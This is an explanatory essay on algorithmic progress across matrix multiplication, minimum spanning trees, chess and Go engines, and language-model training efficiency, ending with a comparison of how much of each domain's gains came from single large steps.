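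The last row came from an OpenAI model, whose proof showed that the exponent could be lowered to 9/4 but gave no procedure for achieving it. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) each supplied one within the month. Pass's algorithm cuts matrices into blocks much as Strassen's does and can get arbitrarily close to the exponent 9/4.

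This was an enormous jump by the standards of the field. The 1990 algorithm had an exponent of about 2.376, and the next 34 years lowered it by only about 0.005. At that pace, going from 2.371 to 2.25 would have taken many centuries. Yet Maier expects no change in practical computing, so a sudden theoretical advance on a class of problems can leave actual running times unchanged.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI also proved the matching lower bound, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. The proof also shows that, for every N, multiplying two N × N matrices takes at least half of N^(9/4) multiplications or divisions. For N = 1,000 that is about 2.8 million. The usual method takes a billion multiplications, so no exact method can reduce the count by more than a factor of about 356.

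### Spanning trees: a famous problem and a factor of four

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest cable layout that joins all the houses in a village. A simple algorithm sorts the links by cost and goes through them from the cheapest, adding each one unless its ends are already connected. With m links, the sorting takes about m log m steps.

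Cristian's *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* recounts that Otakar Borůvka published the first minimum spanning tree algorithm in 1926. By 1995, an algorithm that makes random choices could find the tree in about m steps on average, where m is the number of links in the network. The best algorithm without random choices, from 2000, takes about m × α steps, where α is the inverse of the Ackermann function. α grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. Lecture notes from the University of Alberta in 2025 still described removing the α as an open problem.

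Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed it on 23 November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra), and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result. Aaronson, whose wife had spent about two years on the problem, said it had been a huge open problem for decades. So this class had stood still even though researchers were working on it and no lower bound ruled out a faster algorithm.

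On Sherry and Thompson's measure, the speedup factor is at most 4 for any real network, and constant factors can easily outweigh that. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, reports that the first explicit guarantee, by Eriksson, was 944 comparisons per link. Sorting a billion links takes about 30 comparisons per link. Eriksson's guarantee would beat sorting only in networks with more than about 10²⁸⁴ links.

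Zadeh then lowered the guarantee to 5.824 comparisons per link, fewer than sorting needs for networks of more than a few hundred links. This shows how quickly a constant can fall once someone works on it, but it doesn't make the algorithm faster in practice, because the count leaves out the work between comparisons.

Zadeh also proved that some networks need at least 1.641 comparisons per link. A small network of six points with all 15 possible links illustrates the idea behind the proof. The points are divided into two groups of three. The links inside one group are the cheapest, those inside the other group are the next cheapest, and the nine links between the groups are the most expensive. An algorithm has to find the most expensive link inside each group, which takes two comparisons per group, and the cheapest of the nine links between them, which takes eight. Each of these 12 comparisons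 could go either way, so there are at least 2¹² different sequences of outcomes.

Each of the ten ways to divide the points produces different finished trees, so no sequence can belong to two divisions. The algorithm must therefore allow for at least 10 × 2¹² = 40,960 sequences. Fifteen comparisons have only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes, so in the worst case the algorithm needs at least 16, more than one per link. Zadeh's full proof repeatedly divides much larger networks in a similar way. The worst-case number of comparisons per link can fall by at most another factor of 3.55, from 5.824 to 1.641.

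## Chess and Go: steady ratings with a few jumps

A chess program can produce a legal move at once, and usually a better one if it runs for longer. There is no single right answer for which researchers could track the computing time, so they measure progress by how often a program wins. By that measure, chess programs improved steadily for decades, with one visible jump in 2008. Go programs followed a similar pattern until 2015, when one became so much stronger than the others that people still disagree about how to measure the improvement.

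### What a rating point is worth

The Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human chess players, predicts results from the gap between two ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
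| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Only the gaps mean anything, so it's risky to compare ratings from different lists.

In chess, steady rating gains require exponential growth in search, because each extra level of looking ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine. Grace cites an estimate that a program must be six times as fast to search one level deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed, and each extra level added about 200 points. At these rates, gaining 400 points takes 36 times as much computation, and gaining 1,000 points takes nearly 8,000 times as much. Each doubling of speed adds about 77 points, so hardware that doubles in speed at regular intervals would raise ratings at a steady rate.

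Thompson's rate held only between about 1,400 and 2,000 points. Above that, each level added less. Modern programs show the same pattern over a wider range. For the engine Stockfish, a doubling adds about 300 points when the program has very little computation, around 70 at typical speeds, and only 30 after some ten doublings, according to a comment under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

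### Fifty points a year, and the jump of 2008

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated chess programs since the 1980s by playing them against each other on standard hardware. The top rating on its list rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. Grace found that the data were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of this rise, but very noisy.

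According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best program's rating passed the best human's in 2006. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player was stronger overall. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a phone, searched fewer than 20,000 a second and won a tournament with a performance rating of 2,898, according to *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*. It searched at less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed, and its performance rating was slightly above Kasparov's 1997 rating, though one tournament is a small sample.

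In 2008 the top SSDF rating jumped by the equivalent of four years of ordinary progress, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. A new engine, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead, and at the same time the SSDF had moved some programs to machines with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores.

Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, did not change their hardware at the time, but both also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, so software accounts for part of the gain. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points when the new machines arrived, and Grace found that the SSDF jump exceeded the jumps on the other lists by roughly that amount. Four years of progress is about 200 points. If hardware supplied 120 of them, Rybka 3 was perhaps 80 points ahead of the trend, which is less than two years of progress.

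Lists with fixed hardware have problems too. In 2012 all the top engines on the CEGT list lost around 200 points together. The rating method must have changed, since old programs don't get worse. An organiser of CCRL likewise attributed some of its later jumps to experiments with the method. But ratings on all three lists jumped at about the same time in 2008, so Grace concluded that this jump was real. It accounted for nearly all the progress that top programs made between 2006 and 2013.

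### Old engines on fast machines, new engines on slow ones

A rating list can't show whether today's software would have been as big an improvement on the computers of the 1990s. In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. To isolate the third part he proposed two matches:

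1. Run the old engine on a computer of its own time, and find out how little computation the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on a modern computer, and find out how much computation the old engine needs to beat it.

If the new engine needs a hundredth of the old engine's computation in the first match, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's computation in the second, adaptation accounts for much of the apparent progress.

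A LessWrong user called hippke had already done something close to the first match in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). Hippke ran about 10,000 games with Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine, slowed to various speeds, and matched each speed to the computers of a particular year. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at the speed of a 100 MHz home computer from 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer in 1997. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but the reduction was smaller on the slower machines of the 1980s.

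For the other half, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) used Rebel 6, from a family of engines that were among the strongest of the time. Rebel first lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, which was too one-sided a result to measure the gap between them. In a longer run against Stockfish 13 on identical rented processors, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which implies a gap of about 941 rating points.

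Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1994 computer, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 on a modern one. Subtracting the 941 points from Stockfish's rating puts Rebel at 2,689 on modern hardware. Of the total gain of 1,215 points, 274 (23%) came from about 200 times more computation and 941 (77%) from the new software.

The same tests allow a rough answer to Christiano's question. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel on modern hardware with 1/800 of the computation. Rebel had gained about 36 points per doubling of computation. To make up 941 points at that rate, it would need another 26 doublings, or about 70 million times as much, and more if the returns kept diminishing. Nobody has run that match, and the 274 points mix ratings from two lists, so the 70 million could be wrong by a large factor. But it is so far above 800 that much of the improvement must be scale-dependent, meaning that modern engines' lead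 over old ones grows with the amount of computation.

A comparison over a shorter period found a smaller speedup. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Processors at a similar price became 8 times faster over those years, which added 189 points to the old version's rating. The two versions were 379 points apart on the CCRL list, so hippke credited hardware with half of the progress.

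That share looks too high. The two versions differ by 379 points on equal hardware, so that whole gain comes from software. Adding the 189 points from hardware gives a total of 568, of which hardware accounts for a third. Counting doublings gives a similar answer, with three from hardware and five from software. By hippke's figures, hardware's share falls from about 50% over ten years to 22% over 25, because of diminishing returns. The correction removes most of that fall.

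These games were mostly short, and both engines had 128 megabytes of memory, more than was common in the mid-1990s. According to hippke, memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Christiano wasn't sure, because modern engines rely on large tables of positions they have already examined.

### Neural networks in chess

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses (*truth from zero*, 2017). That 64% score corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points, or about two years of progress at the old rate.

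Stockfish switched to judging positions with a small neural network in version 12, in 2020. The network added at most about 230 of the 379 rating points gained between versions 3 and 13, because about 150 came between versions 8 and 11, before the switch. It probably added far fewer, since the remaining 230 also include all the progress from version 3 to version 8. Neural networks help less on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around one, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 1990s processor.

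### Go before AlphaGo

In Go, players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap, so people describe differences in strength in stones. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was less even from year to year. In an annual challenge match against young human players, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but in another three years it didn't fall at all.

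By the late 2000s the leading Go programs chose moves by Monte Carlo search, which plays out many partly random games from a position and counts how often each side wins. In the middle of the range, doubling the number of simulated games added roughly 100 rating points, enough to win about 65% of games against the same program without the doubling, and each further doubling added less. Software also mattered. In a 2008 test, MoGo played about as well with 64 simulated games per move as the weaker program FatMan did with 1,024.

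### How far AlphaGo broke the trend

AlphaGo kept the search but added two kinds of neural network, "value networks" to evaluate positions and "policy networks" to select moves (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Later versions beat two of the world's best players, Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017.

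DeepMind (2017) published approximate ratings for these versions and for Crazy Stone, a leading older program. The last column shows how many years each lead would have taken at 200 points a year, Christiano's estimate of the earlier pace.

| Program | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crazy Stone | 1,900 | | |
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | 3,100 | 1,200 | 6 |
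| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | 3,700 | 1,800 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master, against Ke Jie | 4,800 | 2,900 | 14.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | about 5,200 | 3,300 | 16.5 |

How much of this gain came from hardware depends on whether the hardware or the method is counted first, as it does for solvers. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. The smallest version that DeepMind tested, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, had a rating of about 2,200, so the new method added 300 points and the extra hardware 900. But an older program would have gained less from the hardware. Twenty-five times as many processors is between four and five doublings, which would add at most about 460 points at Grace's rate and leave about 740 for the method.

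Computation used in training makes it even harder to separate gains from hardware and gains from algorithms. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a later open-source program, plays at a strong amateur level (5 dan) on one processor core with a single simulated game per move, which old programs couldn't manage even on large clusters. The commenter credited hardware for this improvement, because the search algorithms were old and only new machines had made it practical to train the networks.

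In a September 2021 discussion published with Cotra, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how far AlphaGo departed from the earlier trend in Go. Yudkowsky expects AI progress to be far more abrupt than Christiano does. Christiano compared programs by handicap stones. By his account, the best programs of 2012 played at 4 to 5 dan, and the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger about four years later, which is close to one stone a year. AlphaGo Zero added about eight more stones. Allowing for hardware, he estimated that AlphaGo Zero was five or six years ahead of the trend.

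Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the curve look smooth, and he thought Elo was the obvious choice. Christiano replied that the graph showing progress of one stone a year predated AlphaGo, but he redid the calculation in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, which amounted to 16 years of progress in five. That put it 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for the hardware it used while playing, and some more for inflated ratings. This left 7 to 9 years, though his overall best guess was 10, which he conceded was "a lot bigger than 5".

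The estimate for AlphaGo Zero depends heavily on the allowance for inflated ratings. Programs that play mainly against their own earlier versions tend to get inflated ratings. Stockfish's self-tests, for example, show a gap of 631 points between versions 3 and 13, instead of 379. If DeepMind's ratings above the first AlphaGo were inflated by the same proportion, AlphaGo Zero would be about 12 years of progress above the 2012 programs, and only about five years ahead of schedule after the deduction for hardware.

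The size of the jump also depends on the starting date. Christiano's calculation treats the programs of 2012 as about equal to Crazy Stone, which AlphaGo was still playing in 2015. The first AlphaGo was a jump of six years over its rivals of the day, but it was only about two years ahead of the trend from 2012, because progress had slowed in between. The date of superhuman play was also roughly in line with the long trend. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the curve and predicted superhuman play within four years, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates it to 2017. The trend didn't predict how far AlphaGo would surpass the best humans within months.

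Even if they agreed on a number, Christiano and Yudkowsky would draw different lessons from it. Christiano thinks AlphaGo could jump because hardly anyone had invested in Go. Most earlier programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups, whereas the AlphaGo paper has 20 authors. On this view, jumps become rarer as a technology attracts heavy investment. Yudkowsky doubts that investors foresee enough to smooth progress out. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes an argument that AlphaGo contained few new ideas and yet "broke trends on Go performance", so small changes in technique can produce large jumps in ability. The page also raises the question of how good DeepMind's second-best attempt was. If the unpublished versions improved gradually, the jump partly reflected when DeepMind chose to publish, though its rivals would have been just as surprised.

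## Machine learning: how much of the efficiency gain came from a few changes

DeepMind had to train AlphaGo's neural networks before it could play, and language models and image classifiers need training too. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it makes few mistakes on a large set of examples. More computation usually produces a better network, so researchers judge a training method by how little computation it needs to reach a given quality.

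### Compute-equivalent gain in a small example

The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's computation divided by the new method's when both reach the same performance. Here are invented error rates for two methods:

| Units of training computation | Old method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 26% |
| 16 | 32% | 16% |
| 64 | 26% | 10% |

With one unit, the new method gets an error rate of 40%. The old method needs four units to reach the same rate, so the gain is 4. With four units, the new method gets 26%. The old method needs 64 units to match that, so the gain is 16. This is a scale-dependent improvement, like the number field sieve in factoring.

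The measure counts arithmetic operations, so it excludes savings from cheaper chips and better use of them, which can be large. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that the number of operations needed to match an image classifier called ResNet-50 fell about tenfold, while entrants in a public contest cut the price of matching it 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60.

### From 44-fold to 22,000-fold

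The same paper contains the first well-known trend estimate. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation it took to train newer image classifiers to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. GoogLeNet, from 2014, was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. Later networks raised the gain to 11, 21 and 25, and EfficientNet reached 44 in 2019. The computation needed therefore halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have given a gain of 11 over the same period. The figure of 44 depends partly on how long AlexNet's developers trained it. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the images instead of 90, AlexNet would have been almost as accurate and the gain would have been 30.

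*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a statistical model to many image classifiers and found a faster rate, with the compute needed halving about every nine months. The halving time depended heavily on the target accuracy, ranging from 7.7 months for networks that classify 60% of images correctly to about three weeks for those that classify 88% correctly.

For language models, the usual figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and seven colleagues collected results for 231 models on three standard collections of text. The results show each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. The team then fitted this formula:

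loss = (A / Nᵃ) × e^(−a′t) + (B / Dᵇ) × e^(−b′t)

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. The first term is the loss from having too small a model, which shrinks as N grows, and the second is the loss from having too little text, which shrinks as D grows. The exponential factors make both terms shrink over time even if N and D stay the same, and the team credited that decline to better methods.

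Dividing b′ by b expresses this as a saving. If a year of progress lowers the second term as much as doubling the text would, the methods have doubled the "effective" amount of text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text, so adding the rates for parameters and text gives the rate for computation.

The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that compounds to a reduction of about 22,000-fold (later papers usually date the same figure from 2012). The computation developers used grew about a million-fold over those years, so by this estimate better methods supplied a little over 40% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

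Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain, and the paper says its data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold one. The formula also assumes that methods improve equally fast for small and large models. The team tried versions in which the exponents a and b change over time, and these fitted nearly as well, so the data could hardly show whether that assumption is right.

### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a different objection. The formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods in any given year, but some have better methods than others, and each lab decides how much data and computation to use after seeing how well its methods work. If labs with better methods use less data than their rivals, the fit will underestimate the value of data and overestimate progress. If they use more, the error goes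 the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could look like 93% in the first case or 16.5% in the second.

Some evidence supports the first case. The exponent b was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but about 0.04 in the fit. With the larger value, doubling the text lowers the loss about nine times as much on a logarithmic scale, so the same yearly improvement corresponds to only about a ninth as many doublings.

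Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The estimate is probably too drastic. A 22,000-fold gain is about 14 doublings, and a ninth of those doublings is only about a 3-fold gain. Researchers have since measured larger gains directly, even in tiny models.

### Undoing the innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They have revised many of the paper's numbers since November 2025, so older summaries quote different figures.

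They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. It compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss:

| Modern component | Gain over the older one |
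| --- | --- |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer rule for a neuron's output | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

These gains are smaller than those reported in the papers that introduced the components. Gundlach and colleagues found that later tests by other researchers generally showed smaller gains too.

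The gains also don't multiply. When the team reverted four components at once, they expected efficiency to fall 3.55-fold, but it fell only 1.33-fold. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. If the separate gains multiplied, the transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

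Their explanation is that components suit one another. A modern car with a Model T engine would probably run worse than the original Model T, so testing the old engine in a modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The measurements are also rough. When the team used individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the 1.33 became 2.7 and the 7.9 became 5.9.

Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (in which only part of the network processes each word), 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these factors give about 76. The 22,000 figure is still about 290 times larger.

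### Gains that grow with the training run

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes to see whether the transformer's advantage changed. They fitted these curves, where C is the number of operations used in training:

- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the rest for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM. That looks like a small difference, but it compounds. Setting the two losses equal gives the computation that an LSTM would need to match a transformer:

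| Transformer's training computation | LSTM's for the same loss | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The curves cross at around 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would be the better choice.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to the balance between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule under which most of any extra computation went into more parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow at similar rates. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the two rules give very different models:

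| | Parameters | Training text (words or parts of words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan's rule | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| Chinchilla's rule | 6 billion | 370 billion |

By the Chinchilla formula, the second model performs as well as one trained by Kaplan's rule with 3.7 times the computation. The mistake in Kaplan's rule made little difference until training runs became very large. The two rules nearly agree at around 10²⁰ operations, where the gain is only a factor of about 1.2, but at 10²³ it is about 7.

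Gundlach and colleagues took 1.3 × 10²² operations as the size of a leading training run in 2023 and reconstructed the total gain since 2012:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Innovations that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain, which would mean that progress in language models came mostly in a few large jumps. The earlier statistical study estimated the transformer's gain at only a factor of 7.2, but its formula assumed that the transformer reduces loss by a fixed percentage. The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better ways of splitting text or many small innovations could explain the rest, as could errors in the curves.

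### How far the curves can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Ho's review of the evidence for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, says the result depends on "heroically extrapolating" across five powers of ten. The scale dependence could change at larger scales, where nobody has trained LSTMs carefully.

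The total is very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made that gap 25% larger or smaller while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't hold the loss at that value, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is better supported than the total of 3,360.

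The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. In the other direction, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the paper understates scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale. One puts it at 7 for 10²² operations, and the other at 20 for 10²⁰. Neither study supports a constant gain of 2, but they disagree so much that the true gain is hard to guess.

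### 63% a year, or none at all

Suppose a lab adopts mixture-of-experts transformers and then changes only the size of its training runs. If its training computation grows about 3.5-fold a year, then on the curves above its methods seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with the size of the run. Compared with ordinary transformers, the gain stays twofold (assuming it is the same at every size), so the rate of progress is zero.

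Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence. Both rates are correct. A lab that had stayed with LSTMs would fall further behind each year even if nobody invented anything new. Much of the eight-month halving may therefore come from labs scaling up the transformer, which was invented in 2017.

It also means small developers gained much less than large ones. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

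*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress mostly favoured large training runs and gives a formula for an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until T also grows. The paper doesn't claim that this describes the real world, and recent experience counts against it. Ho notes in the Epoch AI review that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data are a likelier explanation than scale-dependent algorithms.

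### Better data

The trend estimates don't separate better algorithms from better training data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gain came from data, though he saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate text.

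*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They judged the models by scores on ten fairly easy tests because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Newer data brought a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

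Multiplying these gains gives 44-fold, but the newest recipe and data together improved on the 2019 pair by only 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years. So these gains don't multiply fully either, even though Patel and Han found that adding the separate effects of recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

The 12-fold figure may not hold for large models. A small model can't learn from much text, so the choice of text matters a great deal. A large model can use far more, and strict filtering may leave so little text that developers have to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as computation grew, until no filtering was best. The figure also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the simpler web text from 2019, probably because the tests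 didn't cover such material.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that the work on recipes was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a test on small models can't show that.

### Cheaper copies of earlier models

Matching an old model is often much easier than the trend figures suggest. In early 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. By early 2026 a program called nanochat could train a model of similar ability for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests a rough split of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software that uses the hardware better, and 8-fold from data. These factors multiply to the right total, but they are guesses that Byrnes did not test.

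Part of the efficiency gain comes from distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one. According to the Epoch AI review, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much computation to train. The 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT. A second developer can therefore reach a given ability with far less computation than the first, partly because the first has already trained the teacher.

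Recent estimates of the yearly saving are far apart:

- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using 38 tests. They found that the computation needed for a fixed level fell about 6-fold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. They left out distilled models and assumed that progress doesn't depend on scale, because they had too little data to check.
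- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took only the models that reached some level of ability with less computation than any before them. The analysis fitted a trend for each level and averaged the trends, using subjective weights. A 60-fold yearly saving is a halving every two months.
- Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI review is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. It covers all stages of training, not just pretraining.

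The 60-fold figure is probably too high as a measure of better training. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the MIRI analysis agreed that 3-fold was too low but thought 60-fold was an overestimate. Developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and test questions leak into the training data. Ho is also sceptical of trends fitted to a handful of models, which have produced estimates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

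*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a leading model to get a given test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips and competition between companies, and the drop is weak evidence about the cost of training.

### Reasoning models

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by rewarding attempts that reach the right answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with about 10 in the middle.

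If that is right, reasoning training brought a larger gain than all the changes tested in the ablation experiments combined. But only part of it was a gain in training efficiency. Epoch AI compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude with longer thinking switched on and off, and attributed about half the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the new training and half to the longer thinking. Longer thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text, so part of the improvement requires extra computation every time a user asks a question. Performance on some tasks, such as creative writing, improved little or not at all.

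The gain from reasoning training may also depend on scale. Forethought points out that a model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward it, and small models may hardly ever succeed. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from the transformer changes with scale, but nobody has yet done the same for reasoning training.

Overall progress seems to have sped up around the time these models arrived. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its index of abilities before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Ho, Denain and colleagues had found a similar break with an earlier version of the index, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming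 and mathematics. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

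## Smooth or lumpy: the domains compared, and the causes

Two changes seem to have supplied most of the efficiency gain in language models, while chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. One way to compare such different histories is to ask how much of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the largest single step:

largest-step share = log(speedup from the largest step) / log(total speedup)

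For integer programming, the largest step was the roughly tenfold speedup of CPLEX 6.5 in 1998, and the total speedup from 1991 to 2007 was a factor of 29,530. On a log scale, the largest step's share of the total is log 10 / log 29,530, or about 22%. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 out of 3,360 to the transformer, which gives a share of 72%. For a textbook problem class that has improved only once, the share is 100%.

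| Domain | Measure | Period | Hardware factor | Algorithm factor | Largest step's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear programming | running time | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 | not known |
| Integer programming (CPLEX) | running time | 1991–2007 | not measured | 29,530 | 22% |
| Integer programming (best solver) | running time | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | not known |
| SAT | instances solved in 15 minutes | about 2000–2019 | 2.2 | 2.2 | not known |
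| Factoring | digits in the record | 1970s–2010 | not separated | not separated | not known |
| Maximum subarray, n = 1,000 | steps on paper | 1977–1982 | none | 1 million | 50% |
| Textbook class with one improvement | steps on paper | varies | none | varies | 100% |
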